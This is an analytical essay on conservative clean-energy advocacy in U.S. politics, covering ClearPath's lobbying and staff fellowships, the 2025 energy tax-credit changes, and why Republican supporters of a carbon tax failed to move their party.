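Conservative clean-energy groups gained federal money for the technologies they favor, and Republicans in Congress regularly listened to them. They did not gain a limit on carbon emissions, which most of them never sought. The evangelical leaders who did seek one, in 2006, met organized resistance from their political allies. ClearPath, a nonprofit that the North Carolina businessman Jay Faison founded in 2014, avoided that fight by promoting policies that placed very little burden on core Republican constituencies.

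### From climate education to Capitol Hill

Faison made his money from SnapAV, which supplied equipment to audio and video installers. He sold the company and put most of his earnings into a foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Filling a Void on the Right* (2020) puts his gift to ClearPath at $165.6 million. Some reports give $175 million because they include another $10 million, which VICE News reported he planned to spend on elections through a separate fund.

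At first he wanted to change Republicans' minds about climate change. *Republican Pours Money Into U.S. Climate, Clean Energy Foundation*, a 2015 Reuters story carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes a foundation that would explain climate science and the business opportunities in solar power to centrist Republicans. Much of this work was online.

By 2016 the plan had changed. ClearPath opened a Washington office that March and started a $1 million digital advertising campaign, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Republicans learn to love clean energy?* In an essay that September, Faison (2016) wrote that "politics drives policy", and that conservatives could support clean energy without agreeing on the cause or extent of climate change. ClearPath could now work with legislators without first changing their minds about the science.

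Faison's staff settled on four priorities: nuclear power, hydropower, cleaner fossil fuels and research. The main fossil-fuel technology was carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it leaves a smokestack so that companies can bury or reuse it. These priorities suited Republicans because carbon capture gives coal and gas companies a future, and Faison could blame the slow progress of nuclear power on federal regulators. He treated solar and wind as useful tools that the left had turned into ends in themselves.

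The organization also began doing more of the work itself. In its first year it spent $800,000 on salaries and more than $8 million on grants. In 2017 it spent $2.7 million on salaries and about $4.8 million on grants. Most of the 2017 grant money went through donor-advised funds, which don't have to disclose who receives it. Faison's original gift would cover salaries and grants at that level for about 22 years. By contrast, Jim Ball, who led the evangelical climate effort, had found that most foundation grants ended before he could connect churchgoers to a policy fight.

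ClearPath divides its work among different types of organization allowed by tax and election law. The charity does research, testifies and educates policymakers. ClearPath Action, which has also taken grants from other donors, endorses bills and campaigns for them. Faison set up a super PAC for elections. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists four outside lobbying firms working in January 2020 for another, similarly named entity, the ClearPath Action Fund. ClearPath's organizations work closely together, and Jeremy Harrell is chief executive of both ClearPath and ClearPath Action.

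### Paying for clean energy without taxing pollution

Innovation framing presents climate policy as support for new technology rather than taxes or limits on emissions. Rich Powell, then ClearPath's executive director, made this argument in full to the House Budget Committee in *Testimony of Richard J. Powell* (2019). He began by saying that climate change is real and that industrial activity is its main cause. But even if the United States stopped emitting carbon tomorrow, he said, growth in developing Asian countries by 2050 would more than replace its current emissions. He argued that those countries will rarely choose clean technology while it costs more or works less well. He therefore wanted the United States to pay to make the technology cheaper and better, export it, and withdraw government support once it can compete.

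His main precedent was natural gas from shale. The federal government and private companies put $500 million into applied research, and about $10 billion in tax incentives followed between 1980 and 2002. Cheap gas then did more than anything else to cut emissions from American power plants over the following decade. The example was a shrewd one to give Republicans because it showed a federal energy program succeeding by supporting drilling.

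Unlike a carbon tax, the carbon capture credit that Congress enlarged in 2018 costs a power plant's owner nothing if the plant keeps emitting. Suppose a plant emits 10 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. A tax of $50 a ton would cost its owner $500 million a year. Under the credit, the owner could instead receive $500 million a year for 12 years by capturing and storing all of it, a sum that the Columbia energy researcher Julio Friedmann calculated at the time. Before the cost of equipment, capturing the carbon is worth $500 million a year to the owner under either policy.

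All taxpayers pay for the credit, so no coal company or oil state has a reason to fight it. The carbon dividend plan, which some senior Republicans backed, would return the revenue to households but would still start with a carbon tax.

Free-market groups did have a reason to object, because a tax credit is a government subsidy. In Capital Research Center's *Green Watch*, an official of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes climate regulation, called ClearPath and green energy companies "infiltrators" in ALEC, which circulates conservative model bills. ClearPath's approach was more successful at removing the industries' motive for opposition than at removing that of the free-market groups.

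### Who gets credit for the laws?

ClearPath takes credit on its website for helping lawmakers pass "the most significant energy laws of our generation". It clearly took part in several campaigns, but it is much harder to show that a law would have failed or looked different without ClearPath.

ClearPath's claim to have won the 2018 carbon capture tax credit is weak. Powell told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he was proud of what ClearPath had accomplished that year, when Congress also increased spending on clean-energy research. But coal companies and other industrial interests had been working on the credit for a decade. CURC, an industry council whose members included many coal companies, traced its own advocacy to the original credit of 2008 (CURC 2018). A quarter of the Senate cosponsored the bill, and labor unions and environmental groups supported it too, according to the Carbon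 Capture Coalition's *U.S. Budget Bill Includes Landmark Carbon Capture Tax Credit*.

The four lead senators were Heidi Heitkamp, John Barrasso and Shelley Moore Capito, all from fossil-fuel states, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who cares about climate change. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *How the Outgoing Republican Congress Quietly Slid Some Climate Protection for Its Friends Past Trump* attributes the result to the industry's need to survive in a warming world and does not mention ClearPath. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, was already cosponsoring a carbon capture bill in September 2016, six months after ClearPath opened its Washington office.

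The Energy Act of 2020 took even longer. It authorized more than 20 full-scale demonstrations of technologies such as advanced reactors and carbon capture, and raised the spending limits of key clean-energy programs by more than half on average. Powell, Kersey and Nelson (2021), writing for ClearPath, trace the act to a bill that Lisa Murkowski, then the Republican chair of the Senate energy committee, began in 2015. The House adjourned without voting on that bill's final text. A second version never reached the Senate floor, and a dispute over refrigerants stalled a third in early 2020. Congress then put the parts that both chambers could accept into its year-end spending law.

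Powell and colleagues themselves give the credit to committee leaders from both parties. Some of ClearPath's role is well documented. Faison testified to Murkowski's committee in 2019, and Powell appeared for Republicans at five climate hearings in about a year. ClearPath Action is on the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's list of supporters of the version that stalled in early 2020. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a centrist think tank, is on the same list, and its *Energy Team Wins Since 2020* (2023) includes the final law among the center's achievements.

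Even less evidence connects ClearPath with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license new reactors more efficiently. Faison had complained about "impossible" licensing since 2016, so the law gave him something he wanted, but his agreement with it doesn't show that ClearPath influenced it.

The most useful testimony comes from David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a mainstream environmental group with no reason to flatter ClearPath. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two groups had joined forces to seek more research money and that the cooperation "has been effective". ClearPath probably made it easier for Republicans to vote for bills that other people had written and that industry already wanted. This resembles what Right on Crime did for prison reform after 2010, except that the industries affected were on ClearPath's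 side.

Much of the emissions reduction that ClearPath expects from the 2020 law comes from regulation, the kind of policy that innovation framing is meant to avoid. Nelson (2021) estimated that the law would cut emissions by 1.4 to 2.5 billion tons of carbon dioxide equivalent over 17 years. Between a third and two-thirds of that, 0.9 billion tons, would come from declining limits that phase out heat-trapping refrigerants. Extending the carbon capture credit would contribute 0.34 to 0.59 billion tons. Research on five technologies would contribute only 0.14 to 1.03 billion tons, and only if Congress funds it fully for ten years.

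### The American Conservation Coalition

ClearPath has experts but not a large membership. The American Conservation Coalition (ACC), which young conservatives founded in 2017, works mainly through its members. It has about 25,000 across all 50 states, according to Hamilton's *Young Climate Activists Reach Across the Aisle To Build Solutions*, an article for the Rockefeller Foundation, one of the ACC's funders. Campus branches recruit students, and local groups clean up parks and coastlines. The cleanups give members direct experience of the environment, which the evangelical network's climate campaign had struggled to offer.

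The ACC's policies are close to ClearPath's. Its six-point "Climate Commitment" favors markets, new technology and exports. Its political affiliate, ACC Action, endorses Republican candidates. In 2023, ACC member Alexander Diaz asked the only audience question at the first Republican presidential debate, about how the candidates would address climate change.

The ACC argues that Republicans will lose young voters if they ignore the issue, and polling gives this some support. Hamilton cites a Pew survey in which 67 percent of Republicans under 30 gave priority to alternative energy, while 75 percent of those 65 and older preferred to expand oil, coal and gas. But only about a quarter of all Republicans called climate change a major threat, almost the same share as ten years earlier.

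### The 2025 budget law

In 2025 Republicans controlled Congress and could cut the clean-energy tax credits in the Democrats' Inflation Reduction Act. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025) and other conservative groups urged Congress to repeal all the act's green subsidies.

House Republicans disagreed about whether to keep the Inflation Reduction Act's (IRA) clean-energy tax credits. *Conservative Climate Caucus leaders press for IRA tax credits* (Axios, 2025) reports that Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa, who leads the 81-member caucus, named five credits that had benefited her state. *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits* (Siegel and Bikales, 2025) reports that 21 House Republicans warned in March that they might vote against the budget bill if it ended the credits. Another 38 complained that "parochial interests" would save too much of the Democrats' law (*Hard-liners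 worry about Republicans caving on climate law*, E&E News).

The version that the House passed in May required new nuclear projects to begin construction by the end of 2028. In the May 23 issue of its newsletter, *The Rundown* (2025), ClearPath Action asked the Senate for a longer deadline because companies expected to start building some reactors only in the early 2030s. It also wanted similar treatment for new types of geothermal power, which draw on heat deep underground. The final law, which President Trump signed on July 4, included both changes.

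| Credit | Under the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar power | Only for projects that began construction before July 5, 2026, or produce electricity before 2028 |
| New nuclear, geothermal, hydropower and storage | Full credit if construction begins before 2034, partial credit if it begins in 2034 or 2035 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept, with new restrictions on foreign ties |
| Carbon capture | Kept, and raised by about 40 percent for carbon dioxide that companies reuse |
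| Clean hydrogen | Only if construction begins before 2028 |
| Electric vehicles | Ended for vehicles acquired after September 30, 2025 |

The electricity deadlines come from the Congressional Research Service's *Technology-Neutral Clean Electricity Tax Credits Under the IRA and the OBBBA* (2026), and those for hydrogen and vehicles from EY's *Final reconciliation legislation modifies some IRA energy credits, repeals others* (2025). The reconciliation law treated the credits unevenly. According to official estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), changes to the two main clean-electricity credits save the government about $152 billion through 2033, while changes to the carbon capture credit cost it $10.9 billion. Companies can claim the larger carbon capture credit for pumping carbon dioxide into old wells to force out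 more oil.

The surviving credits closely match ClearPath's priorities, and the longer nuclear deadline is the best evidence that its lobbying had some effect. But more powerful people wanted the same change. The Republican governors of Indiana and South Carolina wrote to congressional leaders about nuclear credits, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright publicly supported help for nuclear and geothermal power. He did so again in June at an event the ACC co-hosted, so the conservative groups at least gave him a friendly audience.

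ACC Action (2025) reported sending senators more than 1,600 emails during the negotiations, an average of 16 per senator. During the fight over the First Step Act, FreedomWorks had organized thousands of calls to Mitch McConnell's office alone.

Defenders of the wider set of credits had more leverage than they used. In June, 13 House Republicans asked the Senate to soften the cuts (Brugger (2025), in *13 House Republicans urge Senate to save green credits*). The House then passed the final bill by 218 to 214. If two more Republicans had voted against it, the bill would have failed on a tie. Members who had warned about jobs in their districts were not willing to defeat their president's main bill over wind and solar power.

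In the July 3 issue of its newsletter, ClearPath Action welcomed the credits that survived and said the wind and solar deadlines would protect projects already in progress. On its *Tax Policy* page, ClearPath now says that the changes "settled the debate" and give investors long-term confidence. This position is consistent with Powell's view in 2019 that support should end as a technology matures. That principle doesn't describe the law very well, though, because Congress kept the credit for nuclear plants that were already running in 2022, which use mature technology.

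Framing clean energy as innovation seems to have protected the technologies Republicans already liked, but it did little for wind and solar, which many Republicans associated with Democrats.

### Can subsidies alone cut emissions enough?

Doniger objected to ClearPath's approach because he saw research money as only a "building block". He said countries will not stop climate change without legal limits on carbon that eventually fall to zero. A subsidy can make a clean plant cheaper to build, but it doesn't oblige a utility to close the dirty one. Powell replied that government is often the main obstacle to clean energy because it is slow to issue permits and licenses, and that American limits would do little to reduce emissions in Asia.

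In *A Year Later, Trump's Big Beautiful Bill Act Has a Clean Tech Silver Lining*, David Hart of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, makes a stronger case for the credits that survived. He points out that wind and solar are already cheap, so building more of them in the United States hardly changes their price elsewhere. Advanced reactors, new geothermal plants and long-duration energy storage are expensive now but could become much cheaper as companies build more of them, as solar panels did. If American taxpayers cover the early stage, poorer countries might later buy the cheaper technology. Hart therefore thinks the 2025 law could cut global emissions more than the law it replaced, though he calls the rest of Trump's climate record deeply damaging.

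The losses come sooner than these gains and are easier to estimate. *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) summarizes work by Princeton researchers, who expect the 2025 law to add about 190 million tons of emissions a year. ClearPath's own estimate of the emissions savings from the Energy Act of 2020 works out to about 80 to 150 million tons a year, so the 2025 law could more than cancel them.

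New technology also often arrives late. Powell told Congress in 2019 that the first small modular reactor, NuScale's, could be operating by 2026, but NuScale and its utility partners canceled the project in 2023. ClearPath now says that half of the emissions reductions needed to reach net zero must come from technologies not yet on the market. That is a good argument for research, but the other half would have to come from existing technologies, including the two that lost the most in 2025.

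The best defense of ClearPath is that few of the Republicans who voted for research credits would have voted for any carbon limit, so they were not choosing the credits over a limit. The surviving credits are a gain compared with what that Congress would otherwise have done, even if they fall well short of what addressing climate change requires.

### Training conservative staff

ClearPath also tries to supply Republican offices with people who understand energy. On March 26, 2024, it launched the Conservative Climate Leadership Program, which formalized work it had already begun. ClearPath (2024) counted five current and former fellows on Capitol Hill at the time and said the program would address a "significant talent gap" among conservative staff before the coming changes in Congress and the administration. It hoped to reach 15 current or former fellows by the end of the year (Cama, 2024,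 *Conservative clean energy group launches Congress fellowship program*). ClearPath's 2025 and 2026 articles on the program give no total, so it is unclear whether it met that goal.

The director, Dana Faught, came from The Fund for American Studies, where she had worked for more than 15 years and recruited students at colleges and career fairs. ClearPath hired her for her recruiting experience, not for a background in energy.

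The program has three routes. Undergraduates can become interns at ClearPath, recent graduates can spend a year there as policy fellows, and people in the early or middle part of their careers can spend a year in Congress. According to ClearPath's *Are you seeking career opportunities in clean energy policy?*, a congressional placement works like this:

1. The applicant fills in a short online form and goes through ClearPath's selection.
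2. ClearPath makes a conditional offer and looks for a conservative office that suits the person's skills.
3. The office holds a final interview, so the member's staff can still say no. Placement usually takes six to eight weeks from the offer.
4. The fellow works in the office for a year, and ClearPath pays.

In one job posting, ClearPath asks for a college degree and two to five years of related experience. Experience in climate or clean-energy policy is only "a plus", but the applicant must be committed to ClearPath's mission and values, which include limited government and free markets. ClearPath can more easily teach a conservative about reactors than make an energy expert acceptable to a Republican office. The work is ordinary for junior staff: answering constituents' mail, attending hearings, writing memos and tracking bills.

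ClearPath fellows have worked for the House and Senate Western Caucuses, the House science committee and the former House committee on the climate crisis. Another posting offered a communications job with a Republican member of the Conservative Climate Caucus. A free employee is attractive to an office with little money. The arrangement also gives ClearPath a friendly contact in an office that its sister organization may lobby.

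The training covers careers as well as energy. In July 2025, participants played members of Congress and witnesses in a mock hearing on permits and nuclear power (Wiesemann and Carpenter, 2025). That year's fellows also spent three days in Chicago, where they toured Argonne National Laboratory and met its director (White, 2025). ClearPath may help strong performers find their next job among its contacts. One former fellow, Mallory Shaevsky, moved from Capitol Hill to ClearPath's government affairs team.

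Newt Gingrich, who had also signed Right on Crime's statement, endorsed the program at its launch. He said helping young conservatives work on clean energy "would have been unthinkable when I ran Congress." Greg Walden, a former Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the program would make short-term hiring easier and build up the field of conservatives interested in energy. A 2024 newsletter from ClearPath Action identifies Walden as a member of ClearPath's advisory board, so he was not a disinterested judge. But he and Mike Bloomquist, the committee's former staff director, who also endorsed the program, knew what Republican offices looked for in hires.

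The program was later renamed the ClearPath Conservative Leadership Program, dropping the word "climate" but keeping the initials CCLP. ClearPath Action's *The Rundown* (2024) used the old name in July 2024, and Wiesemann and Carpenter used the new one a year later. Neither their article nor ClearPath's current *Leadership Program* page gives a reason for the change. Trump's return to office between those dates may have made "climate" a liability on a young Republican's résumé, but this is a guess, and the Conservative Climate Caucus kept the word in its name. ClearPath still describes its mission as reducing global energy emissions.

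## Why did Republican supporters of a carbon tax fail to move their party?

ClearPath avoided a fight by never asking Republicans to put a price on carbon emissions, but the Climate Leadership Council, founded by the policy activist Ted Halstead, did ask them. In February 2017 it published *The Conservative Case for Carbon Dividends*. Its best-known authors, James Baker and George Shultz, had each served Republican presidents as both secretary of state and secretary of the treasury. Other former officials, economists and oil companies endorsed the plan, but very few Republicans in Congress did. When the House condemned carbon taxes in March 2024, only one Republican voted no.

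### The plan and a family's budget

The plan had four parts:

- Companies would pay a tax of about $40 for each ton of carbon dioxide from the fuels they sold, and the rate would rise over time.
- The government would return all the revenue to the public in equal shares, called carbon dividends.
- Importers would pay for the carbon emitted in making their goods, and American exporters would get a rebate. These "border adjustments" would protect American companies from competitors in countries without a carbon tax.
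- Congress would repeal climate regulations that the tax made unnecessary, including the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's limits on emissions from power plants.

The first version would also have shielded companies from lawsuits over their past emissions, but the Council later dropped this.

The Council estimated that a family of four would receive about $2,000 in the first year. A rough check gives a similar figure. Americans were emitting about 5 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year from energy, so a tax of $40 per ton would raise about $200 billion. That is about $615 for each of 325 million people, or $2,460 for a family of four. The dividend would be smaller if the tax missed some emissions or if companies quickly reduced them.

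At $40 a ton, a $2,000 annual dividend would cover the tax on 50 tons of carbon emissions, so a family whose purchases caused less than that would come out ahead. A family that caused 35 tons would pay $1,400 in tax and gain $600, while one that caused 70 tons would pay $2,800 and lose $800. According to LSU Law's *The Conservative Case for a Carbon Tax*, the tax would add about 40 cents to a gallon of gasoline. A family that bought 1,000 gallons a year would pay $400 more at the pump and have $1,600 of its dividend left for higher prices on electricity, heating and everything else. These sums assume that companies pass the whole tax on to customers. Richer households generally buy more and cause more emissions, so most low- and middle-income families would probably gain.

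In the Wall Street Journal article *A Conservative Answer to Climate Change*, Shultz and Baker (2017) compared the carbon tax plan to an insurance policy and said it needed no heavy-handed regulation. In *A Conservative Case for Climate Action*, Feldstein, Halstead and Mankiw (2017) complained that Obama had left behind a "grab bag of regulations". So conservatives would accept a tax in return for getting rid of the regulations.

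The timing was bad for this trade. In March 2017 President Trump ordered a review of the Clean Power Plan, aiming to undo it, so Republicans could now get the deregulation without the tax. The Council could reply that a later Democratic president might restore the regulations and that only a law would settle the question. But a Republican legislator would have had to vote for a new tax immediately to prevent rules that might never return.

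### Famous names and company logos

The Council's members were open about why they had recruited one another. *A Conservative Plan to Combat Global Warming*, by Martin Feldstein (2017), who had chaired Ronald Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, named Baker, Shultz, former treasury secretary Henry Paulson and the economist Gregory Mankiw "to emphasize the level of conservative support". In January 2019 the Climate Leadership Council added a statement by economists in favor of a rising carbon tax with equal rebates. More than 3,500 economists eventually signed it, including 28 Nobel laureates and all four living former chairs of the Federal Reserve.

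Respect for the endorsers did not become support for the tax. *A Climate Plan That Puts America First*, a YCCD Action web page promoting the plan to conservatives, quotes Mitch McConnell calling Shultz "one of the great statesmen of the 20th century", but McConnell opposed carbon taxes.

Prison reform, which succeeded, also relied on respected conservatives who held no office, including Grover Norquist and David Keene. They led organizations that defined what conservatives believed about taxes and government, and they could defend a politician who followed them. Baker and Shultz had been respected officials, but their party had just nominated Trump over the objections of much of its old leadership. The people best placed to defend a politician who supported a carbon tax opposed the idea, and Norquist's Americans for Tax Reform campaigned against it.

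Critics could point to Halstead's background. He had founded New America, the think tank that later published studies of prison reform and evangelical climate activism by Steven Teles and his co-authors. Capital Research Center's *Creation Care* introduces him as an environmental activist and his Council as part of the "eco-Right". It also quotes a speaker at a New America panel who described the old bipartisan method as gathering "the great and the good" and renting an evangelical, much as national security campaigners used to "rent-a-general". The Council's authors included real Republicans, but it recruited them in much the same way. In the terms Bean and Teles applied to the evangelical campaign, the Council had considerable convening power but little mobilized power.

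Citizens' Climate Lobby's *The Climate Leadership Council's Carbon Dividends Plan* draws the same contrast. The lobby is a volunteer group that also wants a carbon tax with dividends. It tries to show members of Congress that their own constituents support the policy, while the Council sought endorsements from leaders and large companies. The Council's founding corporate members included BP, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil, Ford, General Motors and Microsoft.

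ExxonMobil, which pledged $1 million to the Council's advocacy arm in 2018, had business reasons to like the plan. A single national tax would replace regulations that changed with each president, and it would fall harder on coal than on the natural gas that Exxon sells. But in May 2021 an undercover reporter for Greenpeace's investigative unit recorded Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist, calling the company's support for a carbon tax "an easy talking point" (McGreal, 2021, in the Guardian). According to *Exxon booted from climate group after lobbyist goes off script* (Crowley and Natter, 2021), McCoy said the company knew that such a tax would be almost impossible to pass.

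The Council suspended Exxon that August. Greg Bertelsen, the Council's chief executive, said it would keep bringing together "a broad and diverse group of stakeholders" (Axios, *Exxon suspended from carbon tax group in wake of leaked video scandal*, 2021). Exxon called the suspension counterproductive and said it would continue to promote carbon pricing (Argus Media, *ExxonMobil suspended from climate group*).

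One lobbyist's remark doesn't settle what Exxon's executives believed, but it does point to a general problem with endorsements: endorsers risk little by backing bills that seem unlikely to pass. The scandal can't explain why the plan failed, however, because House Republicans had rejected carbon taxes three years earlier.

### Three votes in the House

Steve Scalise, a Republican leader, twice introduced a House resolution saying that a carbon tax "would be detrimental to American families and businesses". In 2016 no Republican voted against it. In July 2018, after 17 months of the Council's campaign, six Republicans voted against it and 222 voted for it, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *House Votes for Scalise Resolution Opposing Carbon Taxes*. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Resolution vote shows Republican shift on carbon taxes* described this as progress because the resolution's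 margin had shrunk from 74 votes to 49.

The progress didn't last. In March 2024 the House passed a similar resolution condemning a carbon tax by 222 to 196. Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania was the only Republican to vote against it, and ten Democrats voted for it (Washington Examiner's *All but one House Republican votes to condemn carbon tax*).

Several of the six Republicans in 2018 were in unusual electoral positions. Mother Jones' *Republicans Are Finally Talking About a Carbon Tax* (2018) reports that Fitzpatrick, Carlos Curbelo of Florida and Mia Love of Utah were in competitive races that fall, where a moderate vote might help them. Ileana Ros-Lehtinen of Florida, who was retiring, told E&E News in *6 Republicans join Dems in opposing carbon tax resolution* that she wasn't ready to support an actual carbon tax but did not want to "shut the door totally". The other two, Francis Rooney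 of Florida and Trey Hollingsworth of Indiana, held safe Republican seats.

The small group of House Republicans open to a carbon tax almost disappeared, though none of the six ever lost a House primary. Curbelo and Love lost to Democrats in November 2018, and Ros-Lehtinen left as planned. Rooney announced his retirement in 2019, while Republicans were angry with him for considering Trump's impeachment, and Hollingsworth did not run in 2022.

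Ros-Lehtinen credited her change of mind to the Climate Solutions Caucus, a House group that Curbelo co-founded in 2016 with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. But Inside Climate News' *House Votes to Denounce Carbon Taxes. Where Was the Climate Solutions Caucus?* reports that only 4 of the caucus's 43 Republican members opposed Scalise's resolution. Joining the caucus, like signing a statement, was much easier than voting against the resolution.

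### From a domestic tax to a charge on imports

The United States still has no federal carbon tax. Fourteen states have adopted some form of carbon pricing (Windorf and Ye, 2026, *Carbon Pricing Proposals in the 119th Congress*), but none is reliably Republican.

Since then, the plan's charge on imports has attracted the most Republican interest. C2ES's *Developments in Border Carbon Adjustments in the 119th Congress and Abroad* (2026) distinguishes charges tied to a domestic climate policy from stand-alone carbon tariffs. Republican senators Bill Cassidy and Lindsey Graham have proposed a stand-alone tariff. It would charge foreign manufacturers for pollution without taxing Americans' emissions, so it suits a party that has come to like tariffs.

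The Climate Leadership Council has moved in the same direction. In May 2026 it supported Britain's planned border charge but objected to using one global estimate of emissions for goods from every country, which would penalize cleaner producers, including American ones (Climate Leadership Council 2026). Its paper *The Clean Competition Act's Revenue and Policy Implications* estimates the revenue from a Democratic border-charge bill. Most of the articles it published that summer were about critical minerals, the electricity supply and government finance for exports.

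Even this smaller proposal meets resistance. When a report attached to a 2026 spending bill directed the Energy Department to study the emissions data that a border charge would require, the American Energy Alliance and its allies wrote to the energy secretary to object. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog that published the letter, called such a study the first step toward a domestic carbon tax. The Council's history gives some grounds for this suspicion.

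### Bob Inglis and the eight

Republican politicians had already seen a colleague lose his seat after proposing a carbon tax. Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman from South Carolina, proposed one in 2009 and would have used the money to cut payroll taxes. In June 2010 he lost a primary runoff to Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor, who won about 71 percent of the vote. Only one other House Republican seeking reelection lost a primary that year, and he had recently switched from the Democratic Party.

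Inglis has called climate his most enduring heresy, but he had others. He voted for the 2008 bank bailout and opposed the troop surge in Iraq. He also voted to rebuke a fellow South Carolina Republican for shouting "You lie!" at Obama, and told voters to turn off Glenn Beck, then a popular conservative broadcaster. So it is impossible to say how he would have done if he had broken with his party only on climate.

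Inglis voted against the main climate bill of 2009, which would have created a cap-and-trade system. The House passed it by 219 to 212 on June 26 with the support of eight Republicans. Conservative commentators called the eight traitors and blamed them for the bill's narrow passage (Kaplun 2009, *Conservative Ire Rains on 8 'Aye' Republicans*).

The second column below, from the Swing State Project, shows how each district leaned in presidential elections compared with the whole country. "D+7" means the district leaned seven points more Democratic than the country.

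| Republican who voted yes | District's lean | What happened afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Castle, Delaware | D+7 | Lost the Republican primary for the Senate in 2010 |
| Mark Kirk, Illinois | D+6 | Won a Senate seat in 2010; lost the 2016 general election |
| Dave Reichert, Washington | D+3 | Won four more House elections, then retired |
| Frank LoBiondo, New Jersey | D+1 | Won four more House elections, then retired |
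| John McHugh, New York | R+1 | Became Obama's secretary of the Army in 2009 |
| Mary Bono Mack, California | R+3 | Won in 2010; lost the 2012 general election |
| Leonard Lance, New Jersey | R+3 | Won four more House elections; lost the 2018 general election |
| Chris Smith, New Jersey | R+6 | Won every House election through 2024 |

Castle was the only one of the eight to lose a primary. *Lessons from the "Enlightened Eight"*, published in 2010 by the political blog Bleeding Heartland before any of them had lost, cited the group to argue that Republicans could safely vote for the environment. That September, Castle lost his primary to Christine O'Donnell, a Tea Party candidate. His opponents attacked his climate vote, but also his support for the bank bailout, gun control and abortion rights.

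The other careers are more encouraging, but they are weak evidence of whether a typical Republican could have done the same. The eight came from districts that were, on average, almost evenly divided. McHugh already had Obama's nomination when he voted. Kirk told Illinois Republicans within months that he would vote against the bill as a senator. Reichert, LoBiondo, Lance and Smith had kept winning elections and were still in the House in July 2018, nine years after they voted for the bill. Yet none of them defended carbon pricing by joining the six Republicans who voted against Scalise's resolution. They may have seen a carbon tax as worse than cap and trade.

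### Graham, Curbelo and Curtis

Graham's case shows how pressure can work without anyone losing an election. In the fall of 2009 he joined John Kerry, a Democratic senator, to write a climate bill, and the Charleston County Republican Party censured him. He withdrew in April 2010, just before the bill's planned launch. He said this was because Democratic leaders planned to take up immigration first, but by June he said he would vote against the bill. He didn't face a primary until 2014, when he beat six challengers.

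Nobody knows whether Graham could have won that primary after helping to pass a climate law. A count of defeated politicians leaves out those who changed course in time, so it understates the risk if politicians like Graham judged it correctly. It also can't show whether they were too fearful, because they never took the risk.

Curbelo's defeat is weak evidence that supporting a carbon tax hurts Republicans in elections. His South Florida district had voted heavily for Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These Are The Six Republicans Who Voted In Favor Of Carbon Taxes*. He proposed a tax of $24 a ton in July 2018 and lost the general election that November by less than two points, in a year when Democrats gained about 40 House seats. He had also voted to repeal much of Obama's health care law, and Democrats campaigned against repeal throughout the country.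 A Republican who had said nothing about climate would probably have found the district just as hard to hold.

John Curtis of Utah shows that a Republican can make climate a main theme and still win higher office. He founded the Conservative Climate Caucus in 2021 to teach fellow House Republicans about the issue and promote policies that fit their values. In 2024 he won a Senate seat after beating a primary opponent Trump had endorsed. But Curtis did not build his reputation on supporting a carbon tax, and he wasn't among the Republicans who opposed the resolutions of 2018 and 2024. His success suggests that conservative voters will accept a senator who talks about clean energy, but it isn't evidence of what would happen to a Republican who voted for a carbon tax.

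### Can election data settle the question?

The Council and its advocacy arm tried to measure the risk. Rice (2022) reported in *Republican Voters Want Climate Leadership* that members of the Conservative Climate Caucus won 62 primaries that year and lost five. Rice attributed the defeats to redrawn districts, ethics violations or votes against the party on other issues. All 62 winners kept their seats in November, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Republican Support for Climate in the 2022 Elections*.

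These results come from an interested party, and they measure only the risk of joining a caucus. In the accompanying poll, three-quarters of the 1,000 Republican voters surveyed supported a "pollution import fee" on goods from China, Russia and other foreign polluters, but a legislator can infer very little from that about how those voters would react to a tax that raised the price of gasoline.

There is better research on how much the 2009 climate vote hurt Democrats. In *Cap-and-Trade Didn't Kill the Dems*, Levi analyzed 334 House races from 2010. A district's partisan lean, the incumbent's earlier popularity and the incumbent's party explained 95 percent of the variation in results, and the climate vote added almost nothing to that explanation.

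The vote did seem to matter when Levi looked only at 122 Democrats in less secure districts. For each point that a district leaned Republican, a representative who supported the bill lost about half a point. In a district that leaned Republican by ten points, the loss would be five points, with a margin of error of four. By his model, four Democrats probably would have lost if they had voted yes. Levi warned that his method was crude, but The Monkey Cage's *Which Roll Call Votes Hurt the Democrats?* (2010) also found that the votes on health care and cap and trade did the most harm to vulnerable Democrats.

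The Monkey Cage found no such penalty for the bank bailout, perhaps because a Republican president had proposed it and many Republicans had voted for it. This fits the idea that voters judge a policy partly by which party backs it. *One Vote Out of Step?* (2012), a study of the health care vote, found that constituents saw legislators who supported the law as further from their own views, and that this explained most of the votes those legislators lost.

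Something similar could happen to a Republican who supports a carbon tax, but none of these studies tested it. They measured how general-election voters treated Democrats, while a Republican in a safe seat worries about a primary. Too few Republicans have supported a carbon tax to run the same kind of analysis. Of the eight who voted for the 2009 bill, seven ran for office again, and one of them lost a primary. Even if those seven had been a random sample of Republicans, the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk of losing a primary would run from below 1 percent to almost 60 percent. They were not a random sample, since members who expected trouble had good reason to vote no.

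The 2026 midterm elections add more defeats but hardly clarify why these Republicans failed to move their party. *Conservative climate movement faces a blue wave wipeout* (Davidson and Cama, 2026) reports that before the vote, the Conservative Climate Caucus had 66 members, with 15 already leaving the House and 11 in close races. Alex Flint of the Alliance for Market Solutions, a conservative climate group, told Davidson and Cama that Republicans in swing districts use climate to distinguish themselves from their party, and that those districts are the first the party loses when Democrats do well. Curtis said much the same in KSL's *Conservative climate group faces a midterm reckoning* (2026).

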